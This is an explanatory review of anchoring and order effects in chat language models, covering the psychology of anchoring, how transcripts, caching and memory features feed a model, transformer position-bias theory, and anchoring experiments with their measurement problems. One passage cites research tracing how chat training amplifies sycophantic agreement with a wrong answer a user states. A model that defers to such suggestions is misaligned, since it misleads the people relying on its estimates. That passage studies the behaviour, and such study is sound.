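# Anchoring in language model responses: how the latest prompt, earlier answers and the order of text shape what a model says

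## Anchoring, and how a chat model uses a conversation

Anchoring is the influence of a number or suggestion on a later judgement. Someone who has read a high asking price for a house will usually value it more highly than someone who has read a low one, and even irrelevant numbers can have this effect. Psychologists have studied anchoring in people since the 1970s, and researchers have more recently run similar experiments on chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude. These are large language models, programs that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, found anchoring in all eleven models they tested.

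A chat model produces each reply from the text of the conversation, and its own earlier estimate is part of that text. A person asked to reconsider an estimate remembers making it, so the resemblance between anchoring in models and in people can be misleading.

### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) demonstrated the effect by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100, then asking about a quantity such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Participants first judged whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then moved up or down from that number to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink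 the effect. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from an initial value and adjust it too little, but later psychologists have disputed this account.

The starting value can also come from a person's own unfinished work. In the same article, two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw it written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw it written from 1 up to 8. Their median estimates were 2,250 and 512, respectively, while the correct answer is 40,320. Students who started with the large factors had reached a larger number by the time they had to guess.

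The multiplication result is also an *order effect*, meaning that the answer changes when the same information comes in a different order. The effect is called *primacy* when earlier information counts for more, as with the students, and *recency* when later information does. In a *framing effect*, the answer changes when the same facts are worded differently, such as when a surgeon quotes a 90% chance of survival instead of a 10% chance of death. Each effect needs its own test, so an anchoring experiment changes the number, an order experiment moves text without changing it, and a framing experiment rewords the text but keeps the facts the same.

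To compare anchoring across questions, researchers need a common scale. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first collected estimates from a calibration group that had no anchors. They set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates, and then gave the anchors to other participants with the same higher-or-lower question. The resulting measure is the anchoring index:

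anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose the anchors are 100 and 1,000, and the median estimates are 300 and 600. The estimates differ by 300 and the anchors by 900, so the index is 300/900, or 0.33. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means people in effect copied it. The wheel-of-fortune medians give 20/55, or 0.36. Huang and colleagues put typical human values at about 0.4 to 0.6.

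The index measures the gap between two groups, so it cannot show which of the two anchors shifted the estimates. That takes a third group with no anchor. The index also does not measure accuracy. On a few questions, some models' estimates moved the opposite way from the anchors, so Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of the index. Their averages therefore do not distinguish a model that moves towards an anchor from one that moves away from it.

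### What the model reads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend only on the text so far and the model's parameters, which are numbers that its developers set in training and that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

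Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can draw on when it generates a response, including the response itself. In many current Claude models, the window holds up to a million tokens. Engineers also use the term for this size limit, but anchoring depends more on what the window contains than on how much it can hold.

A chat model's input is a transcript of the conversation. Each message, or turn, is labeled by role: "system" for standing instructions from whoever runs the service, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's replies. The transcript also includes files and search results. When a user sends a fifth message, the application also sends the first four and the replies to them. OpenAI's guide to conversation state calls each request "independent and stateless". OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers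 so developers don't have to resend it, but the model's input stays the same, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input at every turn.

Anthropic notes in its interface reference that developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves, instead of using Claude's replies. Unlike psychologists studying people, experimenters can therefore insert an "earlier answer" that the model never gave, or delete one that it did give, and compare the replies. The model has no separate record of the conversation to check the transcript against.

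Reprocessing a long transcript at every turn takes time and costs money, so providers store intermediate results. For each token, every layer of the model computes sets of numbers that later tokens can use. Each position in the text can draw only on itself and earlier positions (the causal mask), so adding text at the end leaves those numbers unchanged and the software can reuse them. Although this store resembles a private memory, it holds only numbers that the model could recompute from the same text. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the system checks whether it has recently processed the same opening text. If so, it reuses the stored version, which by default expires five minutes after its last use. If not, it processes the whole prompt again.

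Both routes produce the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences. Those numbers may encode much that no message states, such as how close the model came to giving a different estimate. But the text and the model's parameters fully determine them, so storing them saves time without adding information.

### Text the user may not see

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and providers usually hide it or show only a summary. Whether the reasoning stays in the context window for the next turn depends on the model. OpenAI's older o3 and o4-mini discarded it after each turn, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models gives the same default for every model released before GPT-5.6, whereas GPT-5.6 models put the available reasoning from earlier turns back into the text. Anthropic's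 Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and their successors keep earlier reasoning by default, and older Opus and Sonnet models drop it. According to Google's *Thought Signatures*, Gemini models began using the reasoning from all previous turns with Gemini 3.5 Flash, provided the application sends back the encrypted records of it.

Experimental results from models whose providers drop earlier reasoning may not hold for models whose providers keep it. When the reasoning is dropped, only the figure the model gave earlier remains, so if a user asks where it came from, the model has to construct an explanation from the visible text. A model that still has its reasoning might defend the figure better, or it might be less likely to change it.

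Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that in the newest Claude models, each block of reasoning is tied to everything before it in the conversation. If a developer edits an earlier message, the request either fails or goes through without the affected reasoning. An experimenter who rewrites an early message may therefore also remove some of the model's earlier reasoning.

Memory features also work by adding text. According to OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, relevant information from a user's past conversations "may be added to new ones". The developer Willison wrote in *Claude Memory* (2025) that ChatGPT placed details of past chats at the start of every conversation. He also cited Shlok Khemani, who had studied the system from the outside and found that its excerpts of recent chats included the user's messages but not the model's replies. Under that design, those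 excerpts could carry a price the user had mentioned into a new chat, but not the model's own estimate.

OpenAI has since rebuilt the feature. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through many past chats and writes a summary of useful context for later ones. In one example, the model answers a question about underwater flash equipment with a generic checklist when it has no memory, but suggests specific products for the user's camera when it does. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude's memory is a set of short files, one per topic, which users can open and edit.

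A new chat is therefore not always a fresh context, meaning a conversation that contains none of the earlier messages. To get one in ChatGPT, a user can open a temporary chat and choose "Unpersonalized", which leaves out existing memories and custom instructions, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

When a conversation outgrows the context window, some chat products drop the oldest messages. Anthropic offers "compaction", which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. After compaction, the model can use an early estimate only if the summary includes it.

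### Two separate claims

The design of chat models supports the claim that a model keeps an assessment from one turn to the next only in the text in its window, including any hidden reasoning and inserted memories. Its parameters hold general knowledge, such as what bicycles tend to cost, but not what it concluded three messages ago.

A model that carries nothing outside the text of a conversation doesn't necessarily give the latest message more weight than earlier text. The two ideas are often presented together, along with the conclusion that the model follows the newest prompt instead of revising its previous answer. Imagine three simple programs that read a transcript and return a price, carrying nothing outside the text. One returns the first number, another returns the average of all the numbers, and the third returns the last number. Given a transcript with an estimate of $400 followed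 by a user's suggestion of $900, they return $400, $650 and $900. Only the third program gives the user's latest message more weight than the earlier estimate.

A language model is far more complicated than these programs, but the weight it gives to early and late text also depends on its design, in this case its architecture and training, and can only be determined by measurement. Some studies have found that early text has more influence, some that late text does, and some that position has no effect.

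### One price in four transcripts

An invented example shows what such measurements have to distinguish. A user describes a second-hand bicycle and asks a model how much it would sell for. The four transcripts differ in whether and when a suggestion of $900 from the user's friend appears.

| Transcript | Text before the final answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | The description and the question | $400 |
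| Suggestion before the answer | The description, the friend's $900 and the question | $550 |
| Suggestion after the answer | The description, the question, the model's answer of $400, then the friend's $900 and a request to estimate again | $600 |
| Suggestion withdrawn | The description, the friend's $900, the question, the model's answer of $550, then a message that the friend had a different bicycle in mind and a request to estimate again | $450 |

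The answer rises by $150, or 30% of the distance from $400 to $900, when the suggestion is in the opening message. It rises by $200, or 40% of the distance, when the suggestion comes after the first answer. The difference isn't necessarily due to recency, because the late-suggestion transcript also contains the model's own $400, which might hold the second answer down, and a repeated request, which might imply that the first answer was wrong and push the second one up. A clean test of order would keep every sentence the same and move only the friend's remark.

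Neither rise is clearly a mistake. The friend may know about bicycles, in which case $900 is evidence and some increase is reasonable.

The withdrawn suggestion is easier to judge. Once the user explains that the friend meant a different bicycle, the $900 has no bearing on the price, and the answer should return to $400. In the example, the latest message lowers the estimate from $550 to only $450, so some earlier text still influenced it. That text could be the friend's $900 or the model's own $550. An experimenter could find out which by deleting the $550 from the transcript and asking again.

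### A standard for revising an estimate

Judging whether an answer moved too far, or not far enough, requires a standard. The usual one is Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × evidence ratio

The evidence ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the hypothesis is that the bicycle will sell for more than $500, and the odds start even, at 1 to 1. Suppose also that a recent service is four times as common among bicycles that sell for more than $500 as among the rest, and a dented frame is half as common, so the ratios are 4 and 1/2. If the seller mentions the service first, the odds rise to 4 to 1, and the dent then lowers them to 2 to 1. If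 the seller mentions the dent first, the odds fall to 1 to 2, and the service then raises them to 2 to 1. The final probability is two thirds in either order, but after the first fact it is 80% if that fact was the service and 33% if it was the dent.

Multiplying the two ratios this way assumes that they do not depend on each other. If dents were rarer among recently serviced bicycles, we would have to calculate the second ratio given the first fact. The ratios would then change with the order of the facts, but the final odds would stay the same.

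This makes order effects easier to diagnose than anchoring. If a model gives 75% after one order and 55% after the other, at least one answer is wrong, and a critic can tell without knowing the right ratios for services and dents. With the friend's $900, the critic first has to decide how much weight the friend's opinion deserves. Mistakes with withdrawn evidence are also easy to diagnose, because its ratio drops out of the product and the odds should return to what the remaining evidence supports.

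The test works only when the order carries no information, but in real conversations it often does. A message that the seller has repaired the dent makes sense only after someone has mentioned the dent, and a price from this morning deserves more weight than one from last year. In such cases a model that gives more weight to the later message is revising its answer correctly.

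## Why the order of text matters to a transformer

Nearly all chat models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and every layer updates all the vectors. The model uses the vector at the final position to choose the next token, so a price near the start of the text or a correction near the end can affect the answer only if information from it reaches that position.

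### Attention and the causal mask

Information moves between positions through attention. In each layer, the network computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, it compares that position's query with the keys of the available tokens, which gives each token a score. The softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then averages the tokens' values using these weights. Training determines which queries match which keys, so a model can learn to give prices a high weight when the question is about a price.

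The causal mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that without the mask, the model could read the next token during training instead of predicting it.

Because of the mask, a later correction cannot change how the network represents earlier text. In the bicycle example with the withdrawn suggestion, the vectors for the friend's "$900" are the same with or without the user's later explanation. So are the vectors for the model's "$550", which it produced with the $900 in its context. Only later positions can combine the old text with the correction. They can give the $900 a weight close to zero, but it has already affected the tokens in between.

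Repeating a prompt partly gets around the mask, because every token in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. When the models did not reason step by step, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly reduced it. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97% on a task that asked for the 25th name in a list of 50. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help, so the extra length does not explain the gain. Gains on multiple-choice questions were larger when the options came before the question, because the options in a single copy cannot draw on the question that follows them.

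When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 combinations, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the rest. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, since models often begin their reasoning by restating the request, which creates a second copy. The mask may therefore affect current reasoning models less than it affected the models in older experiments.

### Eight tokens with equal attention

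A small example shows how the mask can favor early text. Suppose a text has eight tokens, every attention score is equal, and the network has no other way to move information. In the first layer, position 1 can use only itself, position 2 averages the first two tokens, and position 8 averages all eight, giving each a weight of 1/8. After this layer, order has no effect on the result at position 8, because shuffling the tokens leaves their average unchanged.

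In the second layer, position 8 again averages all eight positions, but these now contain averages themselves. Position 1 still holds only the first token, which also makes up half of position 2, a third of position 3 and so on. The first token's share of the result is

(1/8) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) = 0.34

The last token appears only at position 8, where it makes up an eighth of the average, so its share is 1/8 × 1/8, or about 0.016. After two layers, the first token has almost 22 times the influence of the last, although each layer weights the tokens it averages equally. After three layers, the first token's share is 0.56 and the last token's is 0.002. After ten, the first token has more than 99% of the total.

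*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Xinyi Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. In a network with only attention and a causal mask, the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about. This holds even when attention scores are unequal, as long as they stay within fixed limits, because softmax then always gives the first token some weight.

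They also trained small attention networks to find a matching item in a list of eight, with the match equally likely to be at any position. Their test sequences had identical items at two positions and differed only in which of the two was correct. The networks were more accurate when the correct item came early, and adding layers widened the gap.

However, the theorem applies to the first token, not to early text in general. With two layers, the second token in the example also has far more influence than the seventh (0.21 against 0.03), but adding more layers shifts nearly all of that advantage to the first token. In a chat transcript, the first token is usually a formatting marker, and the first price may come hundreds of tokens later.

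Trained models often give the first token a large share of attention regardless of its meaning, a pattern called an attention sink. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) links this to averaging. Later positions average many values, which makes their results less variable, so the first token is a statistical outlier even before training. The first token is often a formatting marker, so heavy attention to it is weak evidence that an early figure of $900 will influence an answer more than a later figure of $400.

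### The direct pathway

Real transformers have another route for information. Each layer adds the result of attention to the position's existing vector instead of replacing it, so part of the vector passes through unchanged. Engineers call this a residual connection. In simplified form:

new vector = (1 − α) × old vector + α × attention average

Here α is the weight on attention, between 0 and 1. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived a formula for each token's share of the final position under this rule, again with equal attention scores. Applied to the eight tokens, it gives these shares:

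| Layers | Weight on attention (α) | First token | Seventh token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (no direct pathway) | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

With two layers and α at 0.5, the last token has the most influence and the first has the second most. The curve is U-shaped, but its lowest point is the seventh token, just before the last. The direct pathway favors only the final token. When a chat model begins a reply, that token is normally part of the marker that opens the model's turn, so the words of a user's correction still have to reach that token through attention.

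The balance also changes with depth. With ten layers, the first token dominates again when α is 0.5, but the U-shape returns when α is 0.1. So the direction of the bias in real models depends on how large their attention updates are.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured this in ten trained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They estimated α for each layer, predicted a curve of each input token's influence, and compared it with how much small changes to each token altered the probability of the model's next token. They measured the error as the average distance influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. The error was 0.62 when the prediction used attention alone, 0.60 with α fixed at one half, and 0.09 with the estimated values of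 α.

The measured influence curves were broad and often U-shaped. When Herasimchyk and colleagues strengthened or weakened the attention updates in six models, the curves shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that the direct pathway gives late text more influence in trained models. But they used ordinary documents instead of conversations, and did not establish whether the influence curves explain how well models perform on tasks.

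### Position encodings

Attention scores do not depend on distance unless the network has some way to represent it. Developers usually add a position encoding, and some encodings favor nearby text. ALiBi, for example, subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to how far back the token is. If the penalty halves a token's weight with every step back, then in one layer of the eight-token example the last token gets a weight of 0.50 and the first gets 0.004.

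Adding layers weakens this preference. With a second layer and no direct pathway, the last token's share falls to 0.25 and the first token's rises to 0.019. Xinyi Wu and colleagues calculated that influence peaks about t/(e^m − 1) tokens before the end, where t is the number of layers and m is the penalty per token. If the weight halves with each token of distance, e^m is 2, so each extra layer moves the peak back about one token.

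Many newer models, including the Qwen models that Herasimchyk and colleagues tested, use rotary encoding (RoPE). It rotates query and key vectors by an angle that grows with position, so attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Xinyi Wu and colleagues found that RoPE favors recent text less strongly than ALiBi. Their proof that RoPE favors nearby tokens assumes that the model relies on the most slowly rotating parts of the vectors. Chowdhury found that removing RoPE from an untrained network left the influence curve almost unchanged. RoPE lets a model favor nearby text, but training determines how strongly it does so.

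### Does the U-shape come from training?

Researchers have often found that models use information at either end of a long prompt better than information in the middle, so performance plotted against position forms a U-shape. Chowdhury argues that the underlying pattern exists before training. He gave a 24-layer Qwen2 network random parameters and measured how sensitive the final position was to each of 2,048 input positions. The sensitivities also formed a U-shape and closely matched his formula.

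A trained version of the same network still had a U-shaped curve, but the ratio between its highest and lowest points grew from about 100 to about 1,000. Training also spread the peak at the end over the final 10–15% of the text. In a conversation, a late message can benefit from this broader peak, but not from one confined to the final token.

Experiments by Xinyi Wu and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite. Their small networks were more accurate at both ends of the input only when the correct item had come first or last in the training data, not when it had been spread evenly across positions.

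These results are compatible, because Chowdhury measured sensitivity and Xinyi Wu and colleagues measured accuracy. A network can be sensitive to a token without using it correctly, and Chowdhury does not claim that his measure tracks retrieval accuracy. Most plausibly, the architecture provides an initial U-shape, and the training data affects how much that shape matters for a particular task. Chowdhury also concludes that ordinary training does not remove the weak middle. His evidence comes mainly from a model with half a billion parameters, but the U-shaped curves in Herasimchyk and colleagues' much larger models support his conclusion.

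*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) also concludes that the mask alone does not produce a recency bias. In its mathematical model, late text gains an advantage only when the direct pathway and the weights used to read out the answer favor it.

### Training on conversations

Developers first train a model on general text and then on conversations. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every stage of this later training uses a chat template, which marks where each message begins and who wrote it. This training teaches the model to reply to the last user message, so the model could also learn to give text in that position extra weight.

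Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company intends its models to behave, a later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one if both have the same level of authority. If a user asks for prices in dollars and later in euros, the model should switch to euros. The model's own earlier messages have no authority. When it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should assume that earlier context still applies.

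Coming late doesn't make a friend's $900 better evidence. But a model might extend what it learned about instructions to claims and numbers, and so give later ones more weight without good reason.

Developers have also trained models to keep using early text. *Llama 2* (2023) describes Ghost Attention, which was designed to make a model follow instructions such as "act as" a public figure throughout a conversation. Meta's researchers attached the instruction to every user message when they generated training conversations, then removed it from all but the first. The model therefore had to learn to follow an instruction that appeared only at the start.

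*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adding the chat template reduced attention to the user's tokens and increased attention to the assistant's tokens in every chat model tested. This shift complicates the idea that chat training simply favors the latest user message, and it could make a model's own earlier estimate more influential. However, the comparison covered only one attention component in a middle layer of each model, and a token's attention weight is not the same as its effect on the answer.

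*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared a chat model with its version from before chat training, using questions that came with a wrong answer stated as fact. The earlier version already had components that carry a stated opinion to the output, and later training amplified them. Chat training may therefore strengthen the effect of a suggestion wherever it appears, which is different from making the model favor the end of the text.

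### Three theorems on unavoidable bias

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, make the much stronger claim that the causal mask makes primacy, anchoring and order effects mathematically unavoidable. They begin by adding up the attention that each position receives from itself and all later positions. If each position divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier positions, the first token receives the most, because every position attends to it. In one layer of the eight-token example, the first token receives 2.72 and the last receives 0.125.

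They then argue that in any model with a causal mask, each token must receive less total attention than the one before it. The proof works only if later positions give equal attention to the two tokens being compared. Suppose a text has three tokens. The first can attend only to itself, the second gives 0.9 of its attention to itself and 0.1 to the first, and the third gives 0.9 to the second and 0.05 to each of the others. The second token then receives 1.8 in total and the first only 1.15, even with the mask.

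Wu, Guo and Yiu's first theorem is that, for any such model, at least one input can be reordered in a way that changes the output. One of its assumptions is that the output depends on position as well as content, which is already very close to the conclusion. The theorem gives good reason to expect order effects, but it doesn't show that early text has more influence than later text. Wu, Guo and Yiu define primacy bias as any change in the output when the input is reversed, so a model that always followed the last number in its input would count as having primacy bias.

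The second theorem states that a model's estimate must contain some information about an anchor that came before the question. The proof treats the anchor's effect as a small addition to the model's internal state and uses a linear approximation to follow it to the output. But later layers in a real network can cancel this addition. For example, a network that always answered $400 would satisfy the theorem's assumptions about attention, but its answers would contain no information about the anchor.

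In practice, almost any change to a prompt slightly alters a model's probabilities, so an anchor very likely has some influence on the model's estimate. This influence counts as anchoring only if the estimate moves towards the anchor. Estimates that always moved away from the anchor would also contain information about it, but they would not show anchoring.

Wu, Guo and Yiu also overestimate the size of this influence. They multiply 32 layers by an average attention weight of 0.05 and an information content of 2 nats to get a minimum of 3.2 nats. A fair coin toss contains 0.69 nats, so in a standard experiment with one high and one low anchor, each equally likely, the model's estimate cannot contain more than 0.69 nats about which anchor it saw. Even with 0.69 in place of 2, the formula gives 1.1 nats, which is still above that limit. They call the 3.2 figure an order-of-magnitude estimate,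 but it cannot be a minimum for such an experiment.

The third theorem is about how much computation it takes to remove order effects by averaging a model's answers over every possible order. Eight items have 40,320 orders, and the number grows factorially. Random sampling takes far fewer runs. By the paper's formula, 2,500 samples are enough to bring the typical error down to 0.01. The theorem applies only to the averaging method. Sorting the items alphabetically before the model reads them would also give the same answer for every original order, and would take a single run.

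### Moving an anchor through eight sentences

Wu, Guo and Yiu also tested twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. They adapted 20 questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring study and placed each anchor in one of eight positions in an eight-sentence passage, with filler sentences around it.

The anchor's effect declined from the first sentence to the eighth. An exponential curve fitted this decline best, explaining 89% of the variation, compared with 81% for a power law and 74% for a straight line. The overall anchoring rates, listed for six of the models, range from 38% to 51%. Two experiments with people reported similar position effects.

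This is evidence of primacy in short passages, but it does not confirm the theorems. The exponential curve depends on an extra assumption about how attention declines, and the equal-attention calculation gives a different curve. The decline may also be small. If the fitted rate of 0.0127 applies per sentence, an anchor in the eighth sentence would have about 9% less effect than one in the first.

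Each model had 200 trials, or about 25 per position, which is too few to cover every combination of question, anchor and position. The models were also old by the time the paper appeared in May 2026. Each passage contained a single anchor, with no earlier model answer or later message to compete with it.

The candidate curves are either flat or change steadily in one direction, so none allows the effect to rise again near the end. Because the work on the direct pathway predicts such a rise, a U-shaped curve was the most important alternative to test.

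## Experiments with one number in one prompt

In most anchoring experiments on language models, researchers give a model one number and one question, then compare its estimates with those it gives after a different number or no number. These experiments are simpler than the eight-sentence test, and nearly all use one of two designs that psychologists had already developed for experiments on people.

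### Two ways to introduce the number

The first design is the higher-or-lower comparison from the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Huang and colleagues used this design for 60 of the 100 questions in their dataset, SynAnchors. In one example, the model gets the question "How many fjords are there in Norway?", followed by "Is it higher or lower than 2500?", and can answer only "Higher" or "Lower". A second message then repeats the question without the number, and the model gives its estimate. Other runs use the same question with a different anchor.

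The second design uses a number that has nothing to do with the question. In one SynAnchors prompt, the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 114" comes just before a question about the weight of a pelican in kilograms. Both are in a single message, and the researchers compare the answers with those the model gives without the first sentence. Other prompts mention the number of socks in a drawer or notifications on a phone.

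Some researchers put the comparison and the estimate in the same message. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), the control prompt asks only for an estimate, while the anchored prompt first tells the model to evaluate the quantity relative to a given number. The two prompts differ in the task as well as the number, and either difference could change the answer. Comparing a high anchor with a low one avoids this problem because both prompts set the same task. The models in this study also answered on an 11-point percentage scale, which can hide small shifts.

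### Eleven models and 100 questions

Huang and colleagues built SynAnchors by having the model DeepSeek-R1 draft questions, which people then checked and filtered. They wanted answers that models were unlikely to have memorized, so they asked, for example, how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter rather than how tall it is. A few questions have no factual answer, such as how much the model would pay for a movie ticket.

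A model's estimate varies from run to run because the software picks each token partly at random, so Huang and colleagues ran each question 100 times per condition. They counted a higher-or-lower question as anchored if the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates differed by more than chance would readily explain (p < 0.05) and the anchoring index exceeded 0.4. For irrelevant numbers, they replaced the index threshold with an average change of more than 20% from the answer without the number.

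These are the results for six of the eleven models:

| Model | Average anchoring index | Higher-or-lower questions counted as anchored | Irrelevant-number questions counted as anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

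Larger models and reasoning models were less affected, especially by irrelevant numbers. Qwen3-235B met the criteria on 2 of the 40 irrelevant-number questions and 20 of the 60 higher-or-lower questions.

The percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. A question with an index of 0.35 does not count as anchored, even if the two groups clearly differ, so the 63% of higher-or-lower questions that GPT-4o "passed" may include many with some anchoring. The smallest models also often gave unusable answers, and at least 10% of Llama-3.2-1B's results on the higher-or-lower questions were invalid.

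The measure for irrelevant numbers can also exceed its 20% cutoff when the number has no effect. Suppose a model answers 300 half the time and 500 the other half, whether or not it has read about the slot machine. If we pair its answers at random, the average change is 27%. The significance test would usually exclude such cases, so the counts are more trustworthy than the average changes. But, as with the absolute anchoring index, neither criterion takes the direction of the change into account. The design also lacked a control sentence about a slot machine with no number in it, so the extra sentence itself may explain some of the shifts.

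### How far the results depend on the design

Other experiments give different figures for the same model. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* tested five models on a pricing scenario, with 20 runs per condition. GPT-4o had an anchoring index of 0.13, well below its SynAnchors average of 0.34, and GPT-4.5 had 0.06. The other three models each gave the same answer in every run, with either anchor. That could mean they resist anchors in general, or only that they had a fixed answer to this scenario.

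In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) combined nine models from three families with three system prompts, three distances between the anchors, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers. This gave 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment, any of which a researcher could reasonably have chosen. The anchoring index ranged from below 0, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Running another version takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher could try many and report only the ones that worked. Vaccaro points out that such a researcher could truthfully report "consistent" anchoring in three models from different families.

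Each version used a single question, so some of this spread is ordinary variation between questions. Vaccaro also presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether anchoring in models is real. Still, the exercise is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how strongly language models in general anchor, especially one from an experiment with one question. Vaccaro recommends that researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before they collect data.

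### Confidence and the size of the shift

An anchor can also change the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers without changing the answer it gives. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, measured these probabilities directly. They tested three Llama and three Qwen models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each family included a model before chat training, its chat version, and a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

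Owusu and Feldman took 50 questions at random from a collection of anchoring experiments on people and added the slot-machine sentence. One question asks how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. The slot machine stops on 64 in the low-anchor version and 79 in the high-anchor version, and the control version omits the sentence. Each question had nine fixed candidate answers, which ranged from 64 to 79 for the Gandhi question. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each candidate and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1.

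They measured the anchor's effect as the total variation distance between the probabilities with and without it:

total variation distance = ½ × the sum, over all candidate answers, of the absolute change in probability

An invented example with three candidate prices for the bicycle shows how this works:

| Condition | $300 | $400 | $500 | Average | Distance from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
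| No number (control) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | $400 | 0 |
| High number, first model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $430 | 0.2 |
| High number, second model | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | $400 | 0.2 |

In the second row, the probabilities change by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.4. Half of that is 0.2, so a fifth of the probability has moved. The formula halves the sum because probability that leaves one answer arrives at another and would otherwise count twice. A distance of 0 means nothing changed, and a distance of 1 means all the probability moved to answers that previously had none.

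The third row has the same distance, but the average price has not moved. The number only made this model less certain. Owusu and Feldman therefore also checked whether the average moved towards the anchor, and it did in 82.5% of cases.

They defined confidence as the probability of the model's most likely answer in the control condition, and accuracy as how close its average answer was to the truth. More confident models shifted less. In the combined analysis, the distance was about 0.04 lower for each standard deviation increase in confidence. Accuracy made no significant difference once confidence was taken into account, so confident models shifted about as little whether they were right or wrong. The main results also held on a larger set of 99 questions.

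The link with confidence is partly arithmetic, because the same change in odds moves much less probability when the model is confident. Suppose there are two candidate answers and an anchor triples the odds of the nearer one. If the model starts at 50% for each, the nearer answer rises to 75%, a distance of 0.25. If it starts 95% sure of the other answer, the nearer one rises from 5% to about 14%, a distance of 0.09.

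Under Bayes' rule, too, someone with a firm opinion should move less on the same evidence than someone who is unsure. Whether the opinion is correct makes no difference, because the person doesn't know that. So the finding does not show that confident models are better at recognizing an irrelevant number. But a developer who doesn't know the right answer could still use it to flag a model's low-confidence estimates as the ones most likely to depend on an irrelevant number.

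The link between confidence and resistance was clearer after chat training. When Owusu and Feldman pooled the two models without chat training, confidence barely predicted resistance. Within the Llama model alone, however, the link was about as strong as in its chat version, and the Qwen model had a weaker one. Owusu and Feldman suggest that pooling hides the pattern because the two models' confidence levels are not on a common scale.

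In the combined analysis, high anchors shifted the probabilities more than low anchors did, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the six models when each was analysed separately. In the direction check, the averages moved towards both high and low anchors at least 92% of the time before chat training. In the chat versions, Llama's averages moved towards high anchors 78% of the time and towards low anchors 64% of the time. Qwen's moved towards high anchors 86% of the time and towards low anchors 50% of the time. Chance would produce 50%, so low anchors changed the Qwen chat model's probabilities without consistently lowering its estimates.

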